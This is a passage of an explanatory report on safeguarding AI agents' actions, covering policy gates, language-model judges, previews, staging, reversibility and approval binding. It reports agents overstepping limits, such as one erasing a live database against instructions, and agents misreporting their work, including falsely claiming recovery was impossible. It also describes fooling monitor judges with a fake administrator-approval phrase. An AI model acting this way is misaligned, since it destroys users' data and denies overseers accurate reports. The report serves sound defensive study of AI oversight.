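The theorem assumes that the answers to the yes-or-no questions are always correct. Under that assumption, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property that at least one sequence of actions obeys, and the gate can recognise, with the memory it has, every sequence that has not yet broken the policy.

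These conditions are enough because the gate tracks the sequence so far and blocks exactly those actions that would break the policy. The executed actions therefore never break the policy, and the gate never blocks an agent that proposes only permitted sequences.

The other half of the proof shows that no gate can do this for a policy that is not a safety property. Such a policy forbids some endless sequence of actions even though each of its beginnings could still continue into a permitted one. Suppose the agent proposes the forbidden sequence one action at a time. At each step, the gate has the same information it would have if the agent were on a permitted sequence. Transparency requires it to allow the action in that case, so it must allow the action here too. The gate therefore lets the whole forbidden sequence through, so it is not sound. Ray shows that this argument also applies to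 a gate that makes some of its decisions at random.

A gate that can only allow or block actions cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If the gate allows a payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the payment is irreversible. If the gate blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but only if the payment can wait. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because the gate would then alter sequences that obeyed the rule.

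A principal who wants something like this rule has to rewrite it. She could require the confirmation before the payment, which is a safety property. Or she could have the gate block every action except the confirmation after a payment. Schneider describes a similar rule under which a seller who has been paid may do nothing except deliver the service. But the seller can still stop working without breaking the rule, and so can an agent that has made a payment.

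### The spending cap and the revocation rule

Ray illustrates the theory with an assistant that sends e-mail and transfers money under three rules. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, it must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and it must not e-mail personal data to anyone not on an approved list.

For the spending cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and each day. Before a transfer, it adds the proposed amount to the total and allows the transfer only if the sum is at or below the cap:

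total so far + proposed amount ≤ cap

Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant proposes three payments to the same hotel on one day.

| Proposed payment | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0 | $300 | Allow |
| $150 | $300 | $450 | Allow |
| $100 | $450 | $550 | Block |

The total stays at $450 after the block, so a later payment of $50 would still go through. A rule applied to each payment separately would have allowed all three. The date has to come from a clock the agent cannot change. Otherwise, the agent could start a new total by reporting a new day.

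The revocation rule needs even less memory because the gate stores only whether the user has revoked access. Once she has, the gate blocks every message. Summer Yue's orders to stop were only text for the model to read, but a stop button connected to such a gate would have blocked any further action the gate controlled, however the model reacted. The rule cannot recall messages the assistant has already sent.

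For both rules, the gate can be sound and transparent at once. It lets no violation through and never stops an agent that complies.

### When the rule needs a judge

Checking the third rule requires two facts. A program can look up whether the recipient is on the approved list, but determining whether an e-mail contains personal data requires understanding what it means. "The guest in 412 needs a wheelchair" contains no name or passport number, but it may still reveal something private. The gate therefore relies on a judge, usually a language model, to give each action a risk score, and blocks the action if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

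A judge can err by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm, which means flagging a harmless action. The miss rate is the share of violations it fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags.

The following figures are invented. Suppose an assistant proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are violations. The judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions.

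- Violations executed: 20 × 0.05 = 1
- Harmless actions stopped: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The gate also stops the other 19 violations, so only about 9% of its stops are justified, which matters if a person has to review them. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but increase false alarms. If the miss rate fell to 1% and the false alarm rate rose to 15% (also invented figures), the expected number of executed violations would fall to 0.2, but the gate would stop about 1,500 harmless actions.

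These rates apply to single actions, and the risk grows when an agent or an attacker tries repeatedly. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of H attempted violations gets through is 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ, where β is the miss rate. At a miss rate of 5%, the chance over 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to show that tuning can reduce errors only so far. For any fixed information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate, however that information is used. If the only information is one judge's score, a principal who wants fewer errors of both kinds needs a better judge or more information.

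More information helps only if the model judging the call uses it. Ray gave three small Qwen models 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction from a tool's output, which carried no authority. The 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, while the half-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in all 123.

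### Choosing a threshold

A principal could set the threshold by collecting known violations, having the judge score them, and choosing a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Ray proves that a version of this procedure keeps the average share of tasks with an executed violation at or below a chosen target. The proof assumes that future violations are statistically interchangeable with the collected ones. With n known violations, a target δ and tasks of H actions, the threshold is the k-th lowest score among those violations, where

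k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down

If k is zero, the procedure can guarantee the target only by blocking every action. For a target of 5%, a principal needs at least 19 known violations if each task has one action, and at least 399 if each task has 20 actions. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks instead of single actions avoids the division by H, but the recorded tasks must then be interchangeable with future ones.

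The problem appeared when Ray tested 23 judges on material from AgentDojo. The set contained only 35 violations, and each calibration used half of them. At a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, missed about 1% of the violations but flagged 78% of the harmless items. The items were also short instructions rather than full tool calls with their history, so the test measures a narrower skill than a real gate needs.

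An attacker can undermine a threshold that works well on ordinary violations. Ray added to the text that the judges read a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval, and changed nothing else. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, with Gemma's rising from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. The test used one phrase at one threshold, so it does not show how a judge would fare against an attacker who tried many phrases. The spending cap and the revocation rule are immune to this attack because their checks do not read the text.

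### When blocking changes what comes next

Developers often measure a judge's error rates on recorded runs in which nothing was blocked. Those rates may not hold once the gate starts to block actions, because the agent receives the refusals and may respond with actions it would not otherwise have proposed. If the gate stops the assistant from e-mailing the traveller's passport number to a hotel, the assistant might ask her what to do, or it might put the number in a booking form, where the judge may be worse at recognising it.

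Ray proves that recorded runs cannot show how often a gate must block to let no violation through. The proof uses two imaginary systems that behave identically as long as nothing is blocked. After a block, one system proposes no further violations, while the other may propose a new one. The gate therefore has to block more often in the second system, even though the recorded runs and the judge's scores are the same for both. A developer can find out which system she has only by running the agent with the gate switched on.

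It can also help if the gate keeps a record of what it has blocked. In Ray's small worked model, an agent makes a second proposal after a block, and the judge always gives it the same low score. But the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one had a high score, and 2% of the time if it had a low score. If at most 5% of runs may be unsafe, the best gate with a full record stops an average of 0.55 harmless actions per run. A gate that uses only the current score and step stops 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold stops 1.14.

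Ray then tested real gates on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent as it worked through AgentDojo tasks containing planted instructions. Each version completed 949 runs. The judges were Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with its own threshold.

| | No gate | 7-billion judge | 3-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
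| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking more than three quarters of all calls. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance. Because the two judges had different thresholds, the comparison does not show that a smaller judge is better.

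In a further 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of these successes may reflect ordinary variation between runs. When Ray repeated the same tasks, the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 without a gate and rose from 4 to 9 with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

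Good results on recorded items also did not carry over to live runs. Gemma-2-9B ranked recorded violations above harmless items about 81% of the time. But when Ray used it as a gate in live runs, at three thresholds on two groups of tasks, it did not significantly reduce attacks at any threshold in either group. All these agents and judges are small by current standards, and the agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a gate built with a leading model would perform, but a developer would still have to test such a gate in live runs.

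### Checking the rules before using them

A mistyped condition might make a rule impossible to trigger, and nobody would notice until something went wrong. An employer who writes a set of rules would therefore want to know whether the rules can ever block anything. Whether a program can always check this depends on what the rules may contain.

Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every set of rules if the rule language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Such a language can express any computation, so the question is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. The gate can still enforce the rules one action at a time, but the employer has no general way to check them beforehand.

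A program can always check a spending cap because the total only goes up. Every total above the cap has the same consequence, so with a cap of $500 and whole-dollar payments, the program needs to consider only the 501 totals from $0 to $500 and a single value for anything higher. The totals for different recipients don't affect one another, so the program needs to examine only one recipient. Ray proves that rules of this kind, including revocation, daily quotas and a requirement to log in first, can always be checked, although the check could take very long in the worst case.

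This is a practical reason to keep rules simple. The class of rules that Ray proves checkable excludes two budgets that refunds can top up, which would require counters that go down, and a rule that hotel spending may not exceed flight spending, which would compare two running totals. An employer could instead count spending before refunds and compare each total with a fixed amount, but this would sometimes block a purchase that a refund would have covered.

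### The right rule and the right actions

A gate can enforce a rule perfectly even if the rule is wrong. The cap of $500 per recipient per day allows $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. It also allows $500 to each of ten recipients, and a payment of $450 to the wrong hotel. A second limit on the total across all recipients would reduce the damage from split payments. Ray's checkable class includes such limits, but somebody has to think of adding them.

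The theorem also assumes that the gate's information is correct. If an attacker gets a new address onto the approved list, the gate will treat it as approved. The theorem covers asking a person in doubtful cases only if she always answers with an action that keeps the sequence within the policy, and Ray makes no claim about people who make mistakes.

These proofs also don't show that every action reaches the gate. Schneider notes that even the simple ban on sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and that some of these ways may be buried deep in the system.

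## Previewing changes before they happen

A spending cap won't stop a payment to the wrong hotel, but the traveller could stop it if she saw it before it went out. A preview shows what an action would do, before the action takes effect.

### What a preview computes

Let s be the current state, such as the traveller's bookings and card balance, and let a be the action the agent proposes. A transition function δ gives the state that follows:

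s′ = δ(s, a)

The preview shows the difference between the current state, s, and the state the command would produce, s′. For example, if cancelling the outbound flight also cancels the return, the preview shows both cancellations even though the command includes only the outbound flight.

This works only if δ is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. Otherwise, the action may produce a different outcome from the one previewed. The model that proposes the action does not have to be deterministic. The assistant might propose a 7 a.m. flight on one run and a 9 a.m. flight on the next, but the preview starts from a single proposal whose details are already fixed.

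An exact preview has three further conditions:

- The previewer must know δ. The employer's software can work out what a change to its own records will do, but the airline's fare rules run on the airline's computers.
- The state must not have changed in any way that matters by the time of commit, when the action takes effect. If the state is t by then, the result is δ(t, a), which may differ from what the traveller saw.
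- The effects must lie within the state that the preview covers. A preview of her bookings won't show that the airline also e-mails a colleague who shares the reservation.

A preview that fails one of these conditions can still help if it marks what it leaves out.

### Plans, dry runs, simulations, staging and undo

Several techniques let a person judge a change before it becomes final. They differ in what has actually run by the time she decides.

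| Technique | What has run when she decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Described plan | Nothing; the model has written what it intends to do | The description may be wrong or incomplete |
| Dry run | The real program has calculated the change without making it | Many services don't offer one |
| Simulation | A substitute for the real system has carried out the action | The substitute may behave differently |
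| Staging | The action has run, but its changes are held apart from the real state | It covers only state that the software can hold apart |
| Undo | The action has taken effect | Reversal may be costly, incomplete or impossible |

A described plan is the weakest of these previews, because it is the model's own prediction. If the model has no information that cancelling one flight cancels both, its plan won't include the second cancellation.

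*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the steps that would reverse a proposed action and shows them before approval. The tested version checks the proposed tool calls against the current state but does not simulate the complete resulting state. A traveller asked to approve a flight cancellation could therefore learn how to get the flight back without learning everything the cancellation would do.

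Staging also works for an agent's memory. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a system that shows a reviewer how a proposed note differs from the current memory. If the note requires approval, the agent cannot retrieve it until the reviewer commits it. If a planted e-mail produced a false note, she could therefore reject it before it affected later trips.

### Terraform and databases

Engineers used previews and staging long before AI agents. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and networks, separates planning from applying. The engineer describes the infrastructure she wants, which is a form of state intent. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the tool then reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with her description and lists the changes that would make them match. It changes nothing until she applies the plan.

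An engineer can save the plan to a file, and HashiCorp says that applying this file performs only the changes listed in it. An unsaved plan is only a forecast. HashiCorp warns that other changes made to the system after the plan is created might alter the final effect, and tells engineers to check again before applying anything.

HashiCorp's hosted service automatically discards a saved plan if another run changes the infrastructure before the engineer confirms the plan, as *Run modes and options* explains. It does the same if Terraform's record of the state changes for another reason. But a change made outside Terraform does not enter that record until Terraform refreshes it, so this rule may not catch every outdated plan.

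Terraform's previews can also include values that can't be known yet, such as the address of a server that doesn't exist. According to Mintlify's *execution plans*, a copy of Terraform documentation, a value known in the plan must stay the same when the engineer applies the plan, while a value marked unknown may be filled in then. A preview of a ticket purchase could likewise fix the flight, price and card but leave the booking reference blank.

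A database transaction is a form of staging, since a program can inspect the combined result of its changes before it commits or discards them all. The transaction covers only changes to the database, so if the program sends an e-mail halfway through and then discards the transaction, the e-mail has still gone out.

### What goes wrong when agents handle files

Most agent products offer neither a dry run nor staging for the commands an agent runs on a user's computer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences by collecting 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had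 explicitly asked for the destructive action.

Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 using the same definitions, and then reviewed its work.

Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and made false claims about what it had done in 11%. An agent's own account is therefore an unreliable record of what changed.

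The causes overlap, so the counts below add up to more than 290.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Took a wrong action (130); did not follow an instruction (56); followed an attacker's instruction (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails failed (147); fixed rules were too loose or too strict (130) |
| User | 105 | Had turned off approval prompts (80); saw a prompt that did not reveal the effects (31) |

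In 28 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, as Summer Yue's did. The most common guardrail failure, found in 77 reports, was that rules on the harness's own file tools did not apply to terminal commands. In another 52, a filter checked the text of a command, even though many different commands can delete the same file.

Of the cases where recoverability was known, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total loss and 17% partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

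These are percentages of published complaints, so the study is much better evidence of how agents cause harm than of how often they do. People who quickly restore a file have little reason to report it, so the 40% probably overstates how often the damage is permanent. Harm that nobody notices is also missing, except where security researchers demonstrated it. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the difference may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain.

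### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that records and controls the effects of commands instead of trying to interpret their text. It has three main mechanisms.

The first is staging. When an agent edits a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the edits there. A map records where the current content of each changed path is stored, or that the agent has deleted the path. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made to the original files, which stay as they were. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and commits or discards the changes. The agent cannot commit them.

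YoloFS runs the actual command on the staged state and shows what the command did, which removes the need to predict δ for files. The preview is accurate even for a program that nobody has read, but only for effects on files.

The second mechanism is the snapshot. By default, YoloFS takes one after each command and shows the agent the files that the command changed. If the agent finds a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, so the user can also review what the agent undid.

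The third, progressive permission, covers access that no snapshot can reverse, such as reading a password file. Each path has one of five settings: allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask before writing. When a command touches a path set to "ask", YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path and the operation. She can answer for that one access or create a standing rule. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access.

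A rule about a path applies to any command that accesses that path. In one test, Codex instead offered to stop asking before running a common text-editing command, which would have let that command edit any file.

### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues created 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. They also ran 112 routine tasks of one file operation each. They compared Claude Code with and without YoloFS and also tested three other agents.

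| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent reversed the damage in 8; changes stayed staged in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Failed 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Failed 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Failed 9; could not run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

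Codex's questions were about whether to run the command outside its restricted environment and did not mention the damage, so the researchers did not count them as successes.

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same agent and model. Nobody told the agent to look for damage, but when it saw the list of changed files, it usually recognised that something was wrong. When the error-checking program deleted two files, the agent noted that this was unusual and went back to the earlier snapshot.

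In the three remaining tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. YoloFS had displayed the deletion correctly, but the agent had no preservation scope requiring it to keep the original folder.

The changes in these three tasks were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment did not test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. A real build can alter thousands of files, and the experiment did not test how well people review long lists.

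On the routine tasks, YoloFS required less than half as many interactions as Claude Code alone, but Codex required as few as YoloFS. The test program approved every request, so it measured how often a user would have to respond but not whether they would respond well. It counted only interactions the agent needed to continue, which excludes the final review before commit.

### Which effects can be undone

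Staging avoids the need for undo, but much of what the travel assistant does affects systems that its harness can't stage. The principal needs to know beforehand which of these actions she could reverse.

An action a is reversible in the strict sense if some later action b restores the earlier state:

δ(δ(s, a), b) = s

Few purchases meet this standard. A traveller who cancels a hotel room may still have to pay a fee. Engineers call this kind of cancellation compensation, meaning a new action that repairs the result without restoring everything.

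Definitions of "irreversible" also differ. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an effect is irreversible if the agent's software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. Buying a fully refundable ticket is therefore irreversible under the first definition, because the airline has to cooperate, but reversible under the second. Under either definition, the traveller needs to know not only the label but also what would remain after a reversal, such as a fee, a lost seat or a message that someone has already read.

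*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that treats effects differently depending on whether software can reverse or delay them. In one example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation e-mail. The system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them and the agent needs the real confirmations. It holds the e-mail until the whole group of actions is ready to commit. If the flight reservation fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the e-mail. In a test, it sent all 500 e-mails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have.

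That result assumes someone has classified each action correctly. The airline and hotel can also see the reservations before commit, and a failed cancellation can leave a booking or charge behind.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of any file or database record before an agent does something destructive to it. This works only for systems under the operator's control. The paper recommends getting human approval before any irreversible action elsewhere.

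The agent shouldn't decide what is reversible. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then claimed that recovery was impossible, but a restore worked. The opposite mistake would be worse, because someone could approve permanent damage believing she could undo it.

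### Checking the state again at commit

Suppose the traveller sees a preview of a $160 increase and approves it ten minutes later. By then, the price may have changed. A common safeguard is to give each record a version number that rises with every update. If the preview used version 17, the system makes the change only when the record is still at version 17.

A version check detects change, but not whether the change matters. A corrected airport address raises the version number just as a higher fare does. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three checks that a system can make at commit:

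- A global check refuses the action if any other tracked change has occurred in the system.
- A version check refuses it if the record the agent read has changed.
- A condition check refuses it only if a stated requirement no longer holds, such as "the increase is at most $160 and the seat is available".

The checks were tested on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as deleting files and granting access, while another program changed the data. In the table, the second and fourth columns give percentages of 3,520 scripted decisions. The third column covers 1,600 cases where the change was harmless and gives the percentage in which the check blocked the action.

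| Check | Unsafe actions | Blocked after a harmless change | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Global | 0 | 100 | 29.0 |
| Version | 0 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Condition | 0 | 0 | 74.4 |

The researchers chose the mixture of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages don't predict results in ordinary use. The version check, which is crude, prevented every unsafe action in this test but also blocked most of the actions that were still safe.

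The condition check can catch only the hazards its list covers. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list did not cover, the condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three. It missed the other two because the relevant facts were in other tables, so the record itself had not changed. The version check is therefore safer when nobody is confident that the list is complete, although it will interrupt people more often.

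The check and the change must also happen as a single step. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of actions were unsafe if the researchers forced another change in between the check and the write. With more natural timing, at most 0.2% were unsafe. The gap is usually short, but an attacker could time a change to fall within it.

The version number should come from the software that read the record, not from the model. When the researchers used the number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been given. If another update moves the record to that wrong number, the check passes even though the record has changed.

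A refusal should give the reason. Small models running on local computers tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given data that might be out of date. That fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was. Larger models may respond differently.

### Four hard cases

The four cases below each violate a different condition for an exact preview.

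| Case | What a preview can show | What the system can only hold back | What people can only compensate for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build command with hidden effects | Changes to files, after a staged run | Network traffic and access to secrets | Data that has already left the computer |
| Fare that changes | The price and terms at a given moment | The purchase, until a final check passes | A completed purchase, through a refund or cancellation |
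| E-mail | The text, attachments and recipients | Sending | What the recipient has learned or done |
| Secret | Which file the agent wants to read | The reading itself, and later messages that could reveal the secret | Exposure, by replacing the secret |

The command "cargo build" turns Rust source code into a working program. Zhong and colleagues describe a build that includes a malicious component, which reads the user's private login key and alters a file that runs whenever she opens a terminal. None of this is visible in the command, so neither a described plan nor an approval prompt would help. Staging would reveal the altered file, but it would not cover a copy of the key sent over the network.

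A system that also controls outgoing traffic can prevent more of the damage. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs commands on a temporary copy of the files, blocks network access by default, and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It checks the file changes and the outbox together before committing them. It stopped the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped it in 14. The researchers designed those workflows around the gaps in existing defences, so the comparison favours their system. A build that must download components also needs some network access, and anything it sends to a permitted site can't be recalled.

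The airline controls both the price and the database, so the traveller's software can't combine its price check with the purchase unless the airline's system allows it. For instance, a purchase request could include a maximum price. If the airline doesn't accept one, the software can only check the price immediately before buying, and the fare could still change between the two steps.

Another solution is a fare hold, which keeps the fare fixed while she decides. Databases do the same for records with locks, which make other programs wait. In Zheng and colleagues' main test, locking the record raised the share of actions completed safely to 89.8%, because harmful changes often had to wait until the action was finished. If the price has risen by the time the hold expires, the assistant should prepare a new preview, because she agreed to the old price. UT Austin gives the same advice for any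 change in the facts a person reviewed.

Software can show the traveller the exact e-mail it will send to the client, but not how the client will react. An outbox lets her cancel the message before it leaves, but while the message waits there, the assistant can't take any step that depends on a reply. If a wrong message has already gone out, she can send a correction, but the client may have cancelled the meeting room by then.

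Reading a file that contains a secret usually leaves the file's contents unchanged (the transition function gives δ(s, a) = s for the files), so a preview of changes would be empty. The read does change what the agent and anyone who receives its messages can find out. *Revisable by Design* treats an agent's context as always reversible, because the harness can delete text from it. But if the model runs on another company's servers, the harness has already sent the secret to that company, and deleting the text from later prompts does not retrieve it.

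The system therefore has to ask before the agent reads the file. If the agent has a good reason to read it, the system can still control what leaves. Cordon tracks which results derive from a secret, including summaries that no longer contain its exact words, and blocks their release to unauthorised destinations. After a leak, the traveller can replace a card number or a password, but not her date of birth.

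## Tying an approval to the action that runs

A preview protects the traveller only if the action she approves is the one that runs. Between her click and the purchase, the assistant could switch to another flight, a fault could send the request twice, or the airline could raise the fare. Approval binding is the guarantee that the executed action is exactly the one approved.

A log entry such as "traveller approved, 10:02" doesn't provide this guarantee, because it answers only the first of four questions:

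- Who approved?
- What did the approver see?
- What did the approval authorise?
- What ran?

The action a person approves can differ from the one that runs. A traveller might read "Thursday flight, $560", click a button that approves whatever purchase an AI assistant has pending, and end up with a ticket for Friday.

The problem is worse with agents than with older software. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who approves a change to shared code. Before agents, she typically also held the credential that put the change into effect, so the same person approved the change and carried it out. Now an agent may hold that credential while she reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can take effect without her.

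### Payment codes

Banks had to solve a similar problem before AI agents existed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer paying online must normally identify herself with at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, which the payment provider may accept only once.

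For online payments, the provider must also make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes it invalid. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. The provider must also protect the information on the customer's screen against tampering, since otherwise she could approve a different payment from the one she sees.

Some purchases, such as online groceries that the shop has yet to weigh, have no fixed price when the customer agrees to them. A European banking federation argued that a customer who had agreed to a variable total should not have to authenticate again when the shop packs her order, which might be at four in the morning. The European Banking Authority did not accept this for increases. If the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must match it. If a card payment's amount is not known in advance,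 the authentication code remains valid for an amount equal to or lower than the one the customer agreed to. If the amount is higher, the customer must authenticate again or the provider must decline the payment.

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. Member states' ambassadors approved the new legislation in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expect that banks will have to comply from the first half of 2028.

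Amount and payee are enough to identify many payments, but not a travel booking. If the assistant bought a ticket for the wrong day from the same airline at the same price, the payment code would still be valid. A broader principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", requires the signer to see exactly the content her signature covers. For a ticket, that content would include the flight, date, passenger, cabin, fare conditions and card.

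### From a complete action to a single-use grant

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies binding to the whole action. It describes EBL-Core, a set of requirements for the last point at which software can stop an action before it affects anything outside. EBL-Core specifies what the checks must cover and how their result leads to permission to act. Existing policy languages such as Cedar can perform the checks.

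The process has five steps:

1. Complete action. The agent's proposal must settle every detail that could affect the outcome, so "book a morning flight" doesn't qualify. Software converts the proposal into a standard form and computes a fingerprint from it, a short code that in practice changes whenever any of those details changes.
2. Decision. A program checks the action against the intent object and two levels of policy. The root policy contains limits that the operational policy cannot relax. The operational policy can add restrictions for everyday use. Both can demand evidence, such as a record of a person's approval.
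3. Release record. The program records its decision and the reason, together with the action's fingerprint, the policy versions, the evidence, the relevant circumstances and a period of validity. The record does not itself permit the agent to do anything.
4. Single-use grant. If the decision was positive, another component verifies the record and issues permission for that one action.
5. Fresh check. When the agent tries to use the grant, software checks that the fingerprint, policy versions, evidence and circumstances are still the same, and that the grant has not been used, revoked or allowed to expire. The action and the change that marks the grant as used must then happen as a single step.

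For properly formed proposals, the decision in step 2 follows this rule:

allow ⇔ (the action fits the intent object) ∧ (the root policy permits it) ∧ (the operational policy permits it) ∧ (all the evidence that either policy demands is valid)

Evidence that is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status does not count as valid.

In the paper's example, a company asks to transfer up to 10,000 USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar) to a recipient it has already approved. The agent proposes to send 7,500 with a fee of at most 25. The root policy caps transfers at 10,000 and requires proof that the recipient is on the approved list and the account has enough money. The operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000 and requires a record that enough people have approved this particular transfer. A proposal for 9,500 would pass the root policy but fail the operational one. If someone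 changes the recipient after the decision, the fingerprint no longer matches and the grant cannot be used.

In EBL-Core, human approval is only one piece of evidence. The grant links the executed action to the program's decision, and the approval record has to link that decision to a person. If the record contained only "transfers approved", EBL-Core would still bind the action to the decision, but nobody could tell whether a person had agreed to this particular transfer.

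Like any version check, the fresh check can fail because of an irrelevant change. In the example, the recorded circumstances include the version number of the company's ledger, so an unrelated payment that changed that number would void the grant even if the account still held plenty of money.

### What the tests of EBL-Core cover

Wu and colleagues built a small program for transfers of this kind and tested it in four ways.

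| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 34 fixed cases, including valid, malformed and forbidden transfers | All produced the expected decision and reason |
| 15 checks of altered records and of expired, revoked or used grants | All produced the expected result |
| 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to use one grant at once | Exactly one request succeeded in each trial |
| 100 trials in which one request used a grant while another revoked it | No transfer took effect after a revocation |

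The third test addresses the common mistake of assuming that a unique number on each grant prevents reuse. Two programs could each accept the same number if neither has a record of the other's acceptance. To prevent this, all the programs need one shared record of the grant's status, which only one of them can change at a time.

These results show that software can implement the rules, but they are weak evidence of security in practice. The researchers, who work at a security company, wrote both the program and the tests. A separate verifier recomputed the decisions, but it used the same code as the main program to produce standard forms and fingerprints, so an error in that code could affect both. The verifier was useful during development, when its result differed from the main program's on whether an empty recipient field was a formatting error or a mismatch with the request.

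The tests also simulated the transfer inside the program's own memory, where a lock could make the transfer and the change in the grant's status happen as a single step. The traveller's software cannot lock an airline's system in this way, so if the connection fails during a purchase, the software may be unable to determine whether a ticket was bought under the grant.

Wu and colleagues also state that EBL-Core cannot establish that the intent object matches what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, or that the outside system does what the grant specifies. It assumes complete mediation, meaning that the agent cannot carry out the action without a grant.

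### Keeping the credential away from the agent

The guarded-commit design of Bindschaedler and colleagues makes the last of these assumptions an explicit condition. Only a small program called the commit adapter, never the agent, holds the credential needed for the irreversible action. The adapter acts only if it finds a valid approval in the records of the workflow leading to that action.

A workflow begins by fixing the version of the policy and the set of earlier approvals it may rely on. When it reaches a step that needs a person, the system saves a copy of the evidence it presents to her. Her decision goes into a ledger that permits additions but no changes, along with her identity, her credentials and the policy version. Before acting, the adapter checks four conditions:

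- The workflow passed through the approval step required for the path it took.
- The approval used the policy version and earlier records that were fixed at the start.
- The item about to take effect is identical to the approved one. If the reviewer edited it, the record must identify the original, her edit and the result.
- Any reused or automatic approval meets the policy's conditions for it.

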